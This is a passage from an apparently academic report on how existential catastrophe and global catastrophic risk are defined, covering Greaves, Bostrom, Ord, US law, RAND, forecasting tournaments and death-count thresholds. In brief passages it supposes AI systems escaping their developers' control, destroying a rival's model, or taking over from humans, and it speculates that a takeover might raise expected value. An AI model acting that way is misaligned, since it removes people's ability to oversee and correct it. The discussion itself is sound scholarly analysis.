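The formula is also slightly broader than the verbal definition, because N − C includes every loss, wherever it falls. If an exploding star wiped out the distant civilisations and their 9,900 units, the loss would be 99 times humanity's benchmark of 100, and the formula would classify the explosion as an existential catastrophe. To match the verbal definition, the formula would have to compare the difference humanity makes before the event with the difference it makes afterwards. That difference is 100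 units in both cases, so humanity's future has lost nothing.

### When extinction would be an improvement

All of this assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves adopts the assumption for simplicity and warns that, unless it is true, the events that meet her definitions may not be very bad.

Suppose that human lives contribute +100 units, that humans' effects on animals contribute −130, and that animals would have +50 without humans. Then N is 100 − 130 + 50 = 20 and X is 50, so the benchmark is −30. If α is one half, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it causes a loss greater than −15. A harmless sneeze, which causes a loss of 0, therefore counts, while human extinction, which causes a loss of −30 (a gain of 30), does not.

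The problem also arises when the benchmark is small but positive. If the effects on animals were −99, the benchmark would be 1, and losing slightly more than half a unit would be an existential catastrophe. Requiring that the event cause some actual loss would rule out the sneeze as an existential catastrophe, but not a stubbed toe.

These numbers are invented, but the view behind them has serious defenders. Mogensen discusses the argument that humans harm so many animals, with so little prospect of stopping, that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable. *The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism* argues that animals should be a central concern for people who want to improve the long-term future, because of their numbers, their capacity for suffering and our ability to influence their lives. Accepting this makes it hard to leave animals out of the calculation,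 though it doesn't commit anyone to welcoming extinction.

A negative benchmark could also arise without animals. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, considers the possibility that there is a limit to how good things can be but not to how bad. The worst futures could then outweigh the best, and preventing extinction could generally make the future worse.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, divides views on human extinction into equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views. Greaves's benchmark suits further-loss views, on which extinction is bad partly because of everything it prevents. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, so for them the benchmark is negative. On equivalence views, how bad extinction is depends entirely on how it happens. A painless extinction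 might then be bad only for the people alive at the time, if at all, so the benchmark would be small. A war that did comparable harm to one generation could meet it even if civilisation recovered completely.

For people who object to humanity because of its effect on animals, Greaves suggests fixing the definition by basing the benchmark only on the intrinsic value of human lives. In the failing example, the benchmark becomes 100, so with α at one half an event must cause a loss of more than 50 units to qualify.

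| Event | Loss | Passes with the benchmark of −30? | Passes with the repaired benchmark of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless sneeze | 0 | Yes | No |
| Painless human extinction | −30 | No | No |
| A permanent tyranny that makes human lives worth nothing | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Permanently worse treatment of animals, from −130 to −200 | 70 | Yes | Yes |

This seems to be what such people would want. Tyranny counts, but extinction still doesn't, since they don't regard it as a loss. The animals remain beneficiaries because their suffering still appears on the left-hand side of the test, though it no longer affects the benchmark.

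The repair doesn't work for someone who thinks that human lives contain more suffering than happiness, because the intrinsic value of those lives would then be negative as well. Greaves leaves those cases open and expects the right benchmark to depend on why a person thinks extinction wouldn't be bad. It is also unclear whether "human lives" should include digital minds. In the 450-unit example, leaving them out would cut the benchmark from 400 to 100, and a loss of 51 units would be enough for an existential catastrophe.

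### Why "potential" becomes expected value

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential. Greaves regards their definitions as essentially equivalent and argues, by considering the alternatives, that potential is just expected value.

Potential could be the value of the best future that remains possible, in which case it can shrink but never grow. If you skip a party where you would have met your soulmate, for example, your life together may be out of reach forever. But hardly anything is strictly impossible. Even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore everyone, so extinction might destroy no potential at all. A more realistic example is a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good after the takeover as before it, even though the takeover is clearly a disaster.

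The obvious reply is that only realistic futures should count. Greaves answers that "realistic" must then be a matter of probability, and that the natural way to account for probability is to weight each future by it, which gives expected value. She rejects the remaining candidate, expected value under the best possible policy, for the reason given in the section on Ord.

Greaves grants that this argument isn't conclusive. Someone could resist it by counting a future as realistic only if its probability is above, say, 5%, and defining potential as the value of the best realistic future. The dictatorship would then destroy humanity's potential, because its 1% chance of escape is below the cut-off. This definition uses probability without taking an average. Its weakness is the cut-off, since a tyranny with a 4.9% chance of escape would be an existential catastrophe and one with a 5.1% chance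 would not.

The difference between the two ideas matters for pessimists. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) loosely follows Ord's definition and distinguishes the same three meanings of potential. It notes that a definition in terms of expected value needs further premises about how much value to expect from the future as things stand.

Suppose someone gives even odds to a future worth 100 and a future worth −110. The expected value is −5 and extinction is worth 0, so Greaves's benchmark is negative and the sneeze again counts as a catastrophe. But if this person measures humanity's potential by the best realistic future, extinction cuts it from 100 to 0 and the sneeze leaves it at 100. Only potential gives a sensible answer here, which is a good reason not to equate it with expected value.

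### Evidence and permanence

Greaves's preferred definition refers to the "permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". The definition still needs to specify which probabilities to use and what makes a loss permanent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord chose objective probabilities so that discovering a catastrophe would not itself count as one. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which reflect how strongly the available evidence supports each possibility, and she handles discoveries differently. In her example, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent while the public still hopes to overthrow it. Suppose freedom would be worth 100 and permanent dictatorship 0. If permanence is 10% likely on the public's evidence, the expected value is 90. It falls to about 0 when people learn the truth.

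Greaves avoids calling this discovery a catastrophe by asking only what it would cause. Learning that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent. So she imagines the same evidence appearing in each possible world, without changing whether the regime is permanent there. The regime is still 10% likely to be permanent, because the evidence is misleading in the other 90% of cases, and the expected value remains 90. Philosophers call this operation counterfactual imaging.

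Using evidential probabilities has the awkward consequence that whether a handover to digital minds counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on how someone describes it. Suppose that people hand the future over to machines that are 95% likely to be conscious on the best evidence, but that in fact feel nothing. Described as a handover to these machines, the event loses little expected value and isn't an existential catastrophe, but it becomes one if it is described as a handover to machines that feel nothing, because nearly all expected value is then lost.

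Greaves also considers a version based on objective chances, the kind President Kennedy meant when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. On this version, the handover would count under either description if a machine's lack of feeling is a settled fact about it. But Greaves leans against this version because it is hard to say which level of description, from chemistry to social science, the chances should be based on.

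Greaves includes the word "permanent" to exclude a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. The victims have no descendants, and life returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, expected value could fall by as much as it would if humanity went extinct. Greaves excludes the case because it is unrealistic, and because the real worries are about losses that stretch across the whole future. It may be less unrealistic if the victims are digital, since Bostrom estimates that one star could run 10²⁵ copies of human brains at once. Greaves's definition would still exclude it, however many victims there were, because their suffering is temporary.

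Grilo likes the word "permanent" because it excludes human extinction followed by the evolution of another intelligent, sentient species. But if a later recovery can cancel a catastrophe, people living under the dictatorship would again have to wait to find out whether they had suffered one. Greaves describes a successful escape as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe, which implies that the takeover was a catastrophe even though people later escaped. "Permanent" is compatible with this if it refers to what people could expect at the time. Just after the takeover, the prospects for every later century were worse, even if things eventually turned out well.

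The table applies Greaves's extinction definition and her expected-value test to the five scenarios, using the 450-unit example and counting every sentient being.

| Scenario | Extinction of intelligent, sentient life? | Share of the benchmark lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flourishing digital minds replace humans | No | 25% |
| 2. Machines that feel nothing replace humans | Yes | 100% |
| 3. Humans flourish, digital minds suffer | No | 150% |
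| 4. Humans flourish, other animals suffer | No | 75% if it comes as a surprise, 23% if it was already 90% likely |
| 5. Humans die out, another species develops language and science | Disputed | 100% if X allows for successors |

The loss in scenario 3 exceeds 100% because the digital minds' contribution falls from 300 to −300, a drop of 600 units against a benchmark of 400. Scenario 4 has the same problem as under the 2015 definition, because suffering that was already 90% likely removes only 30 units when it occurs, from a benchmark that has shrunk to 130.

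### Later usage

Greaves's measure has been adopted more than her wording. *Beyond Existential Risk* cites her paper but keeps Bostrom's definition, which refers to potential. Yet the essay measures how good a future is by the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe, which is much the same as Greaves's measure. In the summary, Forethought describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as human extinction would.

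The essay also questions the focus on drastic losses alone. It recommends working on "grand challenges", where people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. In the 450-unit example, that is 0.4 units out of 400. A law that made digital minds' lives very slightly worse forever could be a grand challenge while falling far short of an existential catastrophe.

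*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) still defines existential AI risk in terms of "humanity's future potential", and it distinguishes human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence. The last could happen even if the human population stayed large and healthy. On Greaves's test, losing influence is not by itself an existential catastrophe. If the machines that took control treated humans well and filled the galaxy with happy digital minds, expected value might rise, and the takeover could be an existential eucatastrophe.

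## Definitions that name only human extinction

Lawmakers, forecasters and many researchers use definitions tied to the human species, though Greaves rejects them. One advantage of these definitions is that people can usually apply them without agreeing about what would make a future good.

### United States law

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2022, describes an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome" in which humans go extinct. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" (6 U.S.C. § 821, 2022).

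For Bostrom and Ord, potential is what a catastrophe destroys, whereas the Act uses the word only to mean that something might happen. Its definition of existential risk covers human extinction, but not a catastrophe that leaves survivors without a future. A dictatorship that could never fall would count as a global catastrophe under the Act because it would harm civilisation. So would a war from which everyone recovered in fifty years, and the Act has no separate term for permanent harm that people survive.

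The Act also has no qualifiers like Bostrom's "premature" or "desirable". On a strict reading, humans would be extinct if they slowly evolved into a wiser species, which is Torres's Problem of Good Extinction. They would also be extinct if they all freely chose to become digital minds, unless "human" includes such minds, and section 821 doesn't define the word.

Animals could matter to a planner working under the Act, but only indirectly. The definition of a "catastrophic incident" includes disruption that severely affects things such as the environment, the economy or national morale. A disaster that poisoned a region's wildlife might therefore qualify, but farming that continued as usual would not, however much the animals suffered.

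These limits are sensible for the people who have to use the Act. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to assess global catastrophic risk and report to Congress at least every ten years. FEMA is not expected to decide whether a digital civilisation would be worth having. Most of the threats the Act lists, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war, are also unlikely to leave any successors, so it hardly matters whether the definition includes them. The exception is emerging technology, which the Act also lists.

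### How RAND read the words

Homeland Security and FEMA asked a research centre run by the policy organisation RAND to do the first assessment. The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) repeats the Act's definition of existential risk and then points out that human extinction is "itself a complex concept".

Accounts of human extinction differ on how many people have to die. Some require the population to reach zero, while others set a low population threshold. Extinction also depends on who counts as human. Willis and colleagues describe a view on which future beings continue humanity if they have "some causal or genealogical connection" to people alive today. People who uploaded their minds to a computer would count. Almost any machine that people built, including Bostrom's giant calculating device, would seem to count too, since a causal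 connection is enough.

They also describe much stricter views, on which humanity's continuation might require the planet where humans evolved, the freedom to undertake meaningful activities, or bodily life in a recognisable human culture. If it requires that planet, humanity could end while billions of ordinary people were living on Mars.

Willis and colleagues accommodate these views rather than choosing between them. They interpret existential risk as involving matters such as wellbeing and the stability of institutions, as well as the number of deaths. Their summary of supervolcanoes, for example, covers deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability and reduced human capabilities. For AI, they include the possibility that humans lose control over their own affairs, which could happen without anyone dying.

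This partly restores what the Act left out. Elsewhere, the same chapter describes existential risk as involving a permanent end of human potential, which is closer to Ord's definition than to the Act's. It also quotes the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, whose account includes "the irreversible end of development" alongside extinction. Official definitions can therefore be broader than the Act's.

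Listing more consequences in a definition doesn't settle whom they affect. If everyone uploaded their minds and no biological humans remained, an analyst would still have to decide whether to record eight billion deaths or none. Adding ecosystems to the list doesn't cover animal welfare either, because an ecosystem can be stable while most of the animals in it suffer.

### Making extinction countable

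Forecasters can't leave this question open, because someone has to judge whether a prediction came true. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

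Willis and colleagues count humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people are left, citing the tournament's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* by Karger and colleagues. This threshold is easy to apply, but it can lead to the wrong conclusion about the long-term future. If only 4,000 people survived a pandemic on a remote island and their population doubled every 50 years, there would be more than eight billion people again after 21 doublings, or 1,050 years. Humanity would have counted as extinct, even though it may have lost very little of its potential by any of the philosophers' definitions.

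The institute's post on the tournament's other questions, written with Bridget Williams, has a definition of "humans". They must be biological creatures, and they must meet at least one of three conditions:

- they descend from the humans of 2022 through a chain of live births;
- they could mate with the humans of 2022 and have viable offspring;
- at least half of a panel of 100 randomly chosen biology professors from 2022 would identify them as *Homo*.

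The word "biological" excludes digital minds, even exact copies of human brains. Biological descendants meet the first condition however much they change, so slow evolution into a wiser species isn't an extinction, and the Problem of Good Extinction mostly disappears. The third condition might even include a Neanderthal recreated in a laboratory. In effect, the definition treats "humanity" as a lineage, like the reading that best fits Bostrom's usage, but limits that lineage to biological beings.

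Williams gives the definition for two questions, about the year of human extinction and the number of humans still to be born. If it also applies to the 5,000 threshold, humanity would count as extinct in a world with a trillion flourishing uploads and 4,999 biological humans.

Defining extinction as the loss of biological humans affects how to read the answers about the year of extinction. The median superforecaster said the year 15,000 and the median expert said 6261. These dates may reflect more than pessimism, because the forecasters also disagreed about whether technology would lead to post-human beings. Anyone who expected people to move happily into computers around the year 3000, leaving no biological humans, should have answered 3000.

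Other forecasting questions use different criteria. *Will humanity go extinct before 2030*, on the prediction market site Manifold, borrows a definition that explicitly excludes AIs and "ems" (emulated brains). It has no threshold of 5,000, so one living human would be enough to show that extinction hadn't happened. Another market, *If humanity survives to 2100*, defines humanity to include any non-biological successors that humans "voluntarily turned into". Bostrom's and Ord's definitions don't require this consent. The market's definition would include willing uploads and exclude machines that took over violently, but it would be hard to apply if only half the population volunteered.

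### The narrowing in recent research

Some academic work wrongly attributes the narrow definition to Bostrom. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), in the journal *Risks*, defines an existential risk as any risk that could cause "the extinction of the human species" and cites Bostrom's 2002 paper as the source. Bostrom's definition in that paper is broader in both its subject and the outcomes it covers, though his looser paraphrase about "humankind as a whole" makes the mistake easy to make. Torres found the narrow definition on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre, as early as 2015.

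Naming only humans affects the calculations in the *Risks* article. Economists use "standing" for the question of whose benefits an analysis includes, which is this report's question about beneficiaries. The article gives equal standing to all present and future humans and none to any post-human species. It justifies this by saying that the literature gives virtually no weight to post-human welfare, which is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁴ years of digital life.

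The article then estimates what it would be worth to halve all the extinction risks that humans create, for one century. Let R be the chance of extinction in any one year. Halving it for 100 years prevents extinction with a probability of roughly 50R. If the risk afterwards goes back to R, humanity can expect to last about another 1/R years. So the gain is about

50R × 1/R = 50 years

whatever R is, as long as it is neither very large nor very small. The article's own model, which stops after 1.6 million years, gives gains of about 35 to 49 years for the risk levels it considers most plausible. With a steady population of 8.4 billion, that comes to between 296 and 412 billion years of human life.

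This benefit is large enough to justify a lot of spending. But the answer would be the same if humans had digital heirs who flourished for a billion years, because their lives add nothing to the total. Post-humans appear once more in the article, as a "competing" species that might drive humans extinct.

*Extinction of the human species* acknowledges that existential risk covers more than extinction, then restricts itself to the simpler question of what could kill everyone, which is reasonable for a review with that title. However, it adds that it may use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, and this causes problems when it cites other people's estimates. It describes Ord's estimate for unaligned AI, one in ten over the next century, as a likelihood of extinction, but Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe of any kind. It also compares his total of one in six with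 an older survey's 19% for extinction, though the two figures measure different things.

### The case for a narrow subject

Torres notes that a definition about the species has objective criteria, whereas Bostrom's is "thoroughly normative". Observation can settle a disagreement about whether *Homo sapiens* still exists, but it may not settle one about whether a civilisation has lost its potential for desirable development.

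Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to how philosophers have defined the field. They argue that Bostrom, Ord, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord all define existential risk by the loss of future value, and that any such definition depends on somebody's view of what is valuable. In practice, they think, the definitions reflect the values of people who combine three uncommon views: that we should explore posthuman ways of living, that we should maximise total wellbeing, and that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second view. A 2007 survey of a transhumanist association found that 90% of its respondents were men.

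Their best example is a world where humans live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition puts this world, like that of the contented hunter-gatherers, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone, which most people would surely find bizarre.

Cremer and Kemp say that leaving "potential" or "value" undefined doesn't help much. Ord leaves the details to the Long Reflection, once humanity is safe. But people can't tell whether they are safe from threats to their potential until they have some idea of what it is. An abstract definition can also hide its author's values, whereas Bostrom at least states his openly. None of these definitions specifies how much value must be lost, or how likely it must be that the loss is permanent, so two careful analysts could classify the same risk differently.

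One proposal is to separate the scientific questions from the ethical ones. Scientists would study the causes and probabilities of extinction and global catastrophes. The public should help answer the ethical questions of whether extinction is bad and which kinds of society are good. *Homo sapiens* is a good subject for this approach because researchers can study the species empirically and ask its living members what future they want.

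### Replies

Cremer and Kemp concede that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, and that how representative a view is has no bearing on whether it's true. Their argument is about who gets to decide, and a definition that names only *Homo sapiens* isn't neutral on that question. Neither hens nor digital minds that don't exist yet can take part in a survey. A public assembly might decide to protect them, but its members would all be human, and a definition that mentions only humans gives them no particular reason to raise the matter.

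Estimating the probability of extinction doesn't seem to commit anyone to a view about who matters. An epidemiologist can estimate the chance that a virus kills everyone without having an opinion on digital minds. But anyone who uses that estimate to decide how much to spend has to say what would be lost. The *Risks* article converts probabilities into years of life, which requires choosing whose lives count.

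Catastrophes other than extinction can also be defined numerically. In an EA Forum comment, Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute explains that a later study asked about "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or unrecoverable collapse. Collapse meant that the world's annual economic output stayed below $1 trillion, or its population below one million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100. The question is precise, although no one will be able to check the answer in time to reward the forecaster, and it includes a catastrophe that the American definition of existential risk leaves out. Lasting tyranny would be harder to define numerically, and a good future for digital minds would be even harder.

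A catastrophe that kills 100% of people causes only slightly more deaths than one that kills 99.9%. The usual reason for treating extinction as far worse, and so giving it its own category, is that it also ends the future. That reason depends on the value of the future, even when the definition mentions only extinction.

### What the public thinks is lost

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether ordinary people share this view. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which gap in badness was greater. Participants who chose the gap between 80% and 100% were treating extinction as uniquely bad. Other participants saw the same three outcomes for the world's zebras. The researchers picked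 zebras because losing them would have little effect on humans, unlike losing pigs or dogs.

The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking. In the "long-term reminder" condition, participants were told to consider the long-term consequences. In the "utopia" condition, they were told that survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way.

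| Version | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Humans, long-term reminder | 50% | 39% |
| Humans, utopia | 77% | 67% |

Participants never had to choose between zebras and humans, so these results don't show that people value them equally. Schubert and colleagues suggest that participants felt strongly for the human victims and so concentrated on the deaths, and nearly as many people die at 80% as at 100%. With zebras, more participants seem to have thought about the species. A version in which people became sterile instead of dying partly supports this explanation. In the UK, the share who found human extinction uniquely bad doubled to 47%, but in the US the rise was smaller and not statistically significant.

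So a definition based on the survival of a species is closer to how people think about zebras than to how they think about humans. This is a problem for anyone who prefers the narrow definition because it is more representative. Without prompting, most participants didn't think the step from near-extinction to extinction was the important one. They came to think so when told how good the future would be, but the narrow definition was supposed to avoid that consideration. Among people dedicated to reducing existential risk, 24 out of 28 thought this step was the important one without any prompting. This may not be a problem for Cremer and Kemp, who also doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line between existential risks and other global catastrophes.

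Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that in three samples from the US and China, 66% to 70% of participants thought extinction within about a century would be bad, 6% to 9% thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither. One of the American surveys defined extinction to mean that "no human being will ever live anymore". This definition would also be met if happy digital minds had replaced everyone. But most participants in that survey imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, so their answers are poor evidence of how they would judge a peaceful succession.

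### The five scenarios

The table applies the ordinary meaning of "human extinction" in the Act, and then the definition of "humans" that Williams reports.

| Scenario | Human extinction under the Act? | Human extinction for the forecasters? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flourishing digital minds replace humans | Yes, unless "human" covers digital minds | Yes |
| 2. Machines that feel nothing replace humans | Yes | Yes |
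| 3. Humans flourish, digital minds suffer | No | No |
| 4. Humans flourish, other animals suffer | No | No |
| 5. Humans die out, another species develops language and science | Yes | Yes, unless biologists would call the newcomers *Homo* |

A narrow definition gives the same answer for scenarios 1 and 2, although one contains an enormous number of happy lives and the other contains none. Someone designing humanity's successors couldn't learn from such a definition why it matters whether those successors can feel. One might argue that the uploads of particular people in scenario 1 are still human, but that argument would be much weaker for artificial minds that never resembled anyone.

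Scenario 3 isn't an existential catastrophe under the Act, and whether it is a global catastrophe depends on what "human civilization" includes. If the digital minds work, vote and write books alongside humans, their permanent misery is surely a significant harm to that civilisation. If their owners keep them as tools, a court or an agency could easily decide that human civilisation had not been significantly harmed. The animals in scenario 4 are less likely to count, because hardly anyone would call hens members of human civilisation.

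Scenario 5 is hard to classify under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, but it is the easiest case for the narrow definition. Under the Act, it counts as human extinction because humans have died out and the new species isn't human. But the classification would be the same whether the new species built something wonderful or never appeared at all.

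## Global catastrophic risk thresholds that count human deaths

The US Act's definition of global catastrophic risk contains no number, so two officials could disagree about whether a famine that killed five million people had significantly harmed human civilization. Other definitions set a numerical threshold, usually of human deaths. Such a threshold isn't about anyone's long-term potential, so it has no bearer in the sense that Bostrom's and Ord's definitions do. But it does determine who the beneficiaries are, because nothing that happens to anyone outside the count changes the total.

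### Where the thresholds lie

Bostrom and Cirkovic loosely define a global catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. In their examples, an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would qualify, even if part of the world escaped it, but an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not. They leave everything in between vague and see no need yet for a precise cut-off.

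Later writers have tended to treat the upper example as a threshold. Baum's review of the book gives the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, or more. A paper submitted to the UN's disaster risk office, which Willis and colleagues quote, uses the same two figures as minimums. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) instead treat the whole vague range as the minimum, and give dollar figures a tenth of the original ones.

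Other thresholds are shares of humanity. In 1999, Atkinson required the death of at least a quarter of all people, and a 2016 report by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues required a tenth. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* mentions 10% only as a figure that people have "sometimes" used, and adds that a precise cut-off may not be possible or meaningful. The table converts these shares into numbers of deaths, using a world population of about 8.3 billion.

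| Source | Threshold | Size today |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10,000 deaths or $10 billion is too little, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion is enough, and the range between is vague | 10 million people are 0.12% of humanity |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Death of 10% of humanity | 830 million people |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Death of or serious harm to more than 10% of humanity | 830 million people |
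| Atkinson | Death of at least 25% of humanity | 2.1 billion people |

The highest figure is about 200 times the lowest. A pandemic that killed 500 million people would be fifty times as deadly as Bostrom and Cirkovic's example, but it would not count as a global catastrophe under any of the percentage thresholds. The number of deaths needed to meet a percentage threshold also rises as the population grows. A tenth of humanity was about 750 million people in 2016 and is about 80 million more now.

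Laws on AI use far smaller numbers. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most powerful models will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A California Assembly committee analysis records that an earlier draft set the casualty figure at 100. Like the larger thresholds, the law counts harm to people and property. It uses "catastrophic" for the kind of risk that companies have to assess and report, so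 a low threshold makes sense without implying that 51 deaths are a catastrophe for the world. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### What a death count leaves out

If a virus killed every wild bird on Earth in one winter but never infected a person, the number of human deaths would be zero. If crops later failed and people starved, the loss of the birds would count only because it had led to human deaths. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) includes ecological collapse but introduces it, like the other risks, as a danger to "human life on Earth". Baum thought biodiversity was the most glaring omission from Bostrom and Cirkovic's book. Adding it would help, but neither biodiversity nor ecosystem stability measures how well individual animals live.

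A different virus might leave a billion people in severe pain for the rest of their lives without shortening those lives. The death count would again be zero. The Global Challenges Foundation's wording handles this case better because it includes serious harm, and a billion people are about 12% of humanity.

People can also lose their freedom without anyone dying. A small group with good enough surveillance might take over every government without firing a shot. Bostrom and Cirkovic would surely object to leaving this out, since their book has a chapter on totalitarian governments. Willis and colleagues count totalitarian governments among the past catastrophes that have passed 10 million deaths, but only because those regimes killed so many people. A totalitarian government that didn't need to kill anyone would never reach that threshold.

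Thresholds that count deaths omit people who are never born. If something made every human sterile tomorrow, humanity would be extinct in a little over a century, but everybody might die of the same causes and at the same ages as they would have anyway, leaving no additional deaths to count. The forecasting site Metaculus has used a slightly different test, a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years. Universal sterility would not meet that threshold either. About 60 million people die each year, so five years without births would reduce the population by only 300 million, or less than 4%.

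A death count can also include too much. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million. Taken literally, the 10 million threshold makes each of them a new global catastrophe every year. Since hardly anyone uses the term that way, they infer that the threshold is meant for new events that begin suddenly, and note that civilisation has so far survived both diseases. They acknowledge that this reading would exclude slow processes such as the damage from climate change, and could affect which dangers governments pay attention to. Bostrom and Cirkovic themselves wrote that it would be "perverse" if studying possible catastrophes distracted people from actual ones.

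Even if a threshold of 10 million deaths counted animals as well as humans, excluding continuing causes would still leave out the largest single cause of animal deaths at human hands. By a low estimate, farming and similar industries kill 100 billion vertebrates a year, or 10 million in less than an hour. A threshold that included these deaths would be useless for picking out unusual events, so anyone who used it would want to treat them as part of the background, as they do cancer deaths.

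### Animals and software as property

Most of these examples involve no deaths, but some would be very expensive, and the damage clause is meant to cover those. A $10 trillion threshold can capture a collapse of trade or the ruin of a continent's farmland. It can also capture some harm to animals and digital minds, at whatever price people put on them.

If a hen is worth $5 to its owner, a disease would have to kill two trillion hens to do $10 trillion of direct damage, whether they die quickly or slowly. A hen that lives in misery but lays normally adds nothing to the damage, because the farmer loses nothing. If misery makes it lay fewer eggs, the damage is the price of the missing eggs. Wild animals that nobody owns, eats or pays to look at have no price, so their deaths add nothing either.

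SB 53 says that property can be "tangible or intangible", which would presumably cover a company's AI models. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and erased a rival company's model worth $2 billion, the incident would pass the law's damage threshold. The loss counted under the law would be the company's, and it would be the same whether or not the erased model was a digital mind that could feel.

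The damage clause can count a benefit to digital workers as a catastrophe. If a company owned a billion of them, each valued at $20,000 and all of them suffering, there would be no damage as long as they kept working. If a court freed them, the company would lose $20 trillion of assets, twice what Bostrom and Cirkovic's example requires. An economist might answer that freeing them only transfers the value of their labour from the company to the workers. This is a good answer, but it relies on treating the workers as people who can own something. The other approach, counting only the owner's loss, has an ugly precedent. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate the slave owners and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

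### What would count as a digital death

Another way to repair the threshold would be to count the deaths of digital minds alongside human deaths, but this requires deciding what counts as one death. For humans the answer is rarely in doubt, because each living body normally has one person in it and a person who dies doesn't come back. Neither is true of software, which people can copy, pause and restore.

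The table compares two ways of counting deaths for a hypothetical company that runs 12 million copies of one digital mind. Under the first, each running copy is a separate life, which ends when that copy stops for good. Under the second, a death occurs only when a distinct mind is gone and no copy or record of it remains.

| What happens | Deaths if each running copy is a life | Deaths if only distinct minds count |
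|---|---|---|
| The company pauses every copy for a year, then restarts them | 0 | 0 |
| The company deletes all but one of the copies while they are still identical | 11,999,999 | 0 |
| A fault erases every copy, and engineers restore them from last week's backup | 12 million | 0, though each mind has lost a week |
| A fault erases every copy and every backup | 12 million | Between 1 and 12 million, depending on how different the copies had become |

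So the same fault could count as a global catastrophe or a single death. Even the first row is less simple than it looks. If someone pauses a mind and never restarts it, the mind hasn't clearly died at any particular time, because nothing has destroyed it.

If each running copy of an AI system counts as a subject, ordinary use could cross a threshold set in deaths. Chalmers discusses the possibility that every conversation starts and stops a separate subject, in which case a popular system might reach 10 million deaths in an afternoon of light use. Counting only distinct minds would avoid this, but someone could then torture and delete a million identical copies without adding to the death toll, as long as one backup survived.

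One could count lost experience instead of deaths. This is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to decide when two copies have become two people. In the third row, 12 million minds each lose a week, which comes to about 230,000 years. But a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain could have a thousand years of experience in one calendar year, so someone would still have to decide whether to count calendar time or experienced time. Losing a week also isn't obviously bad if the week was horrible.

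Another problem with percentage thresholds is that they depend on who is counted in the population. If 8.3 billion humans shared the world with 8.3 trillion digital minds and the population included both, the death of every human would reduce it by about 0.1%. Under a 10% threshold, human extinction would be about a hundred times too small to count as a global catastrophe. To avoid this, the definition would need separate percentages for humans and digital minds, and somebody would have to choose the groups.

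### The defence of a rough number

None of this would have surprised the people who proposed the thresholds. Bostrom and Cirkovic defined global catastrophic risk by damage to human well-being and used the numbers to show the order of magnitude. The Global Challenges Foundation presents its 10% threshold similarly. It is a bit unfair to criticize these rough markers for not being a complete theory of what matters.

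Counting human deaths works well as a marker of global catastrophe for the familiar dangers. Willis and colleagues report that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and destroy hundreds of trillions of dollars of economic value. Such a war would be a global catastrophe on almost any measure. It would also be terrible for a great many animals, so a threshold that counts only human deaths still classifies it correctly.

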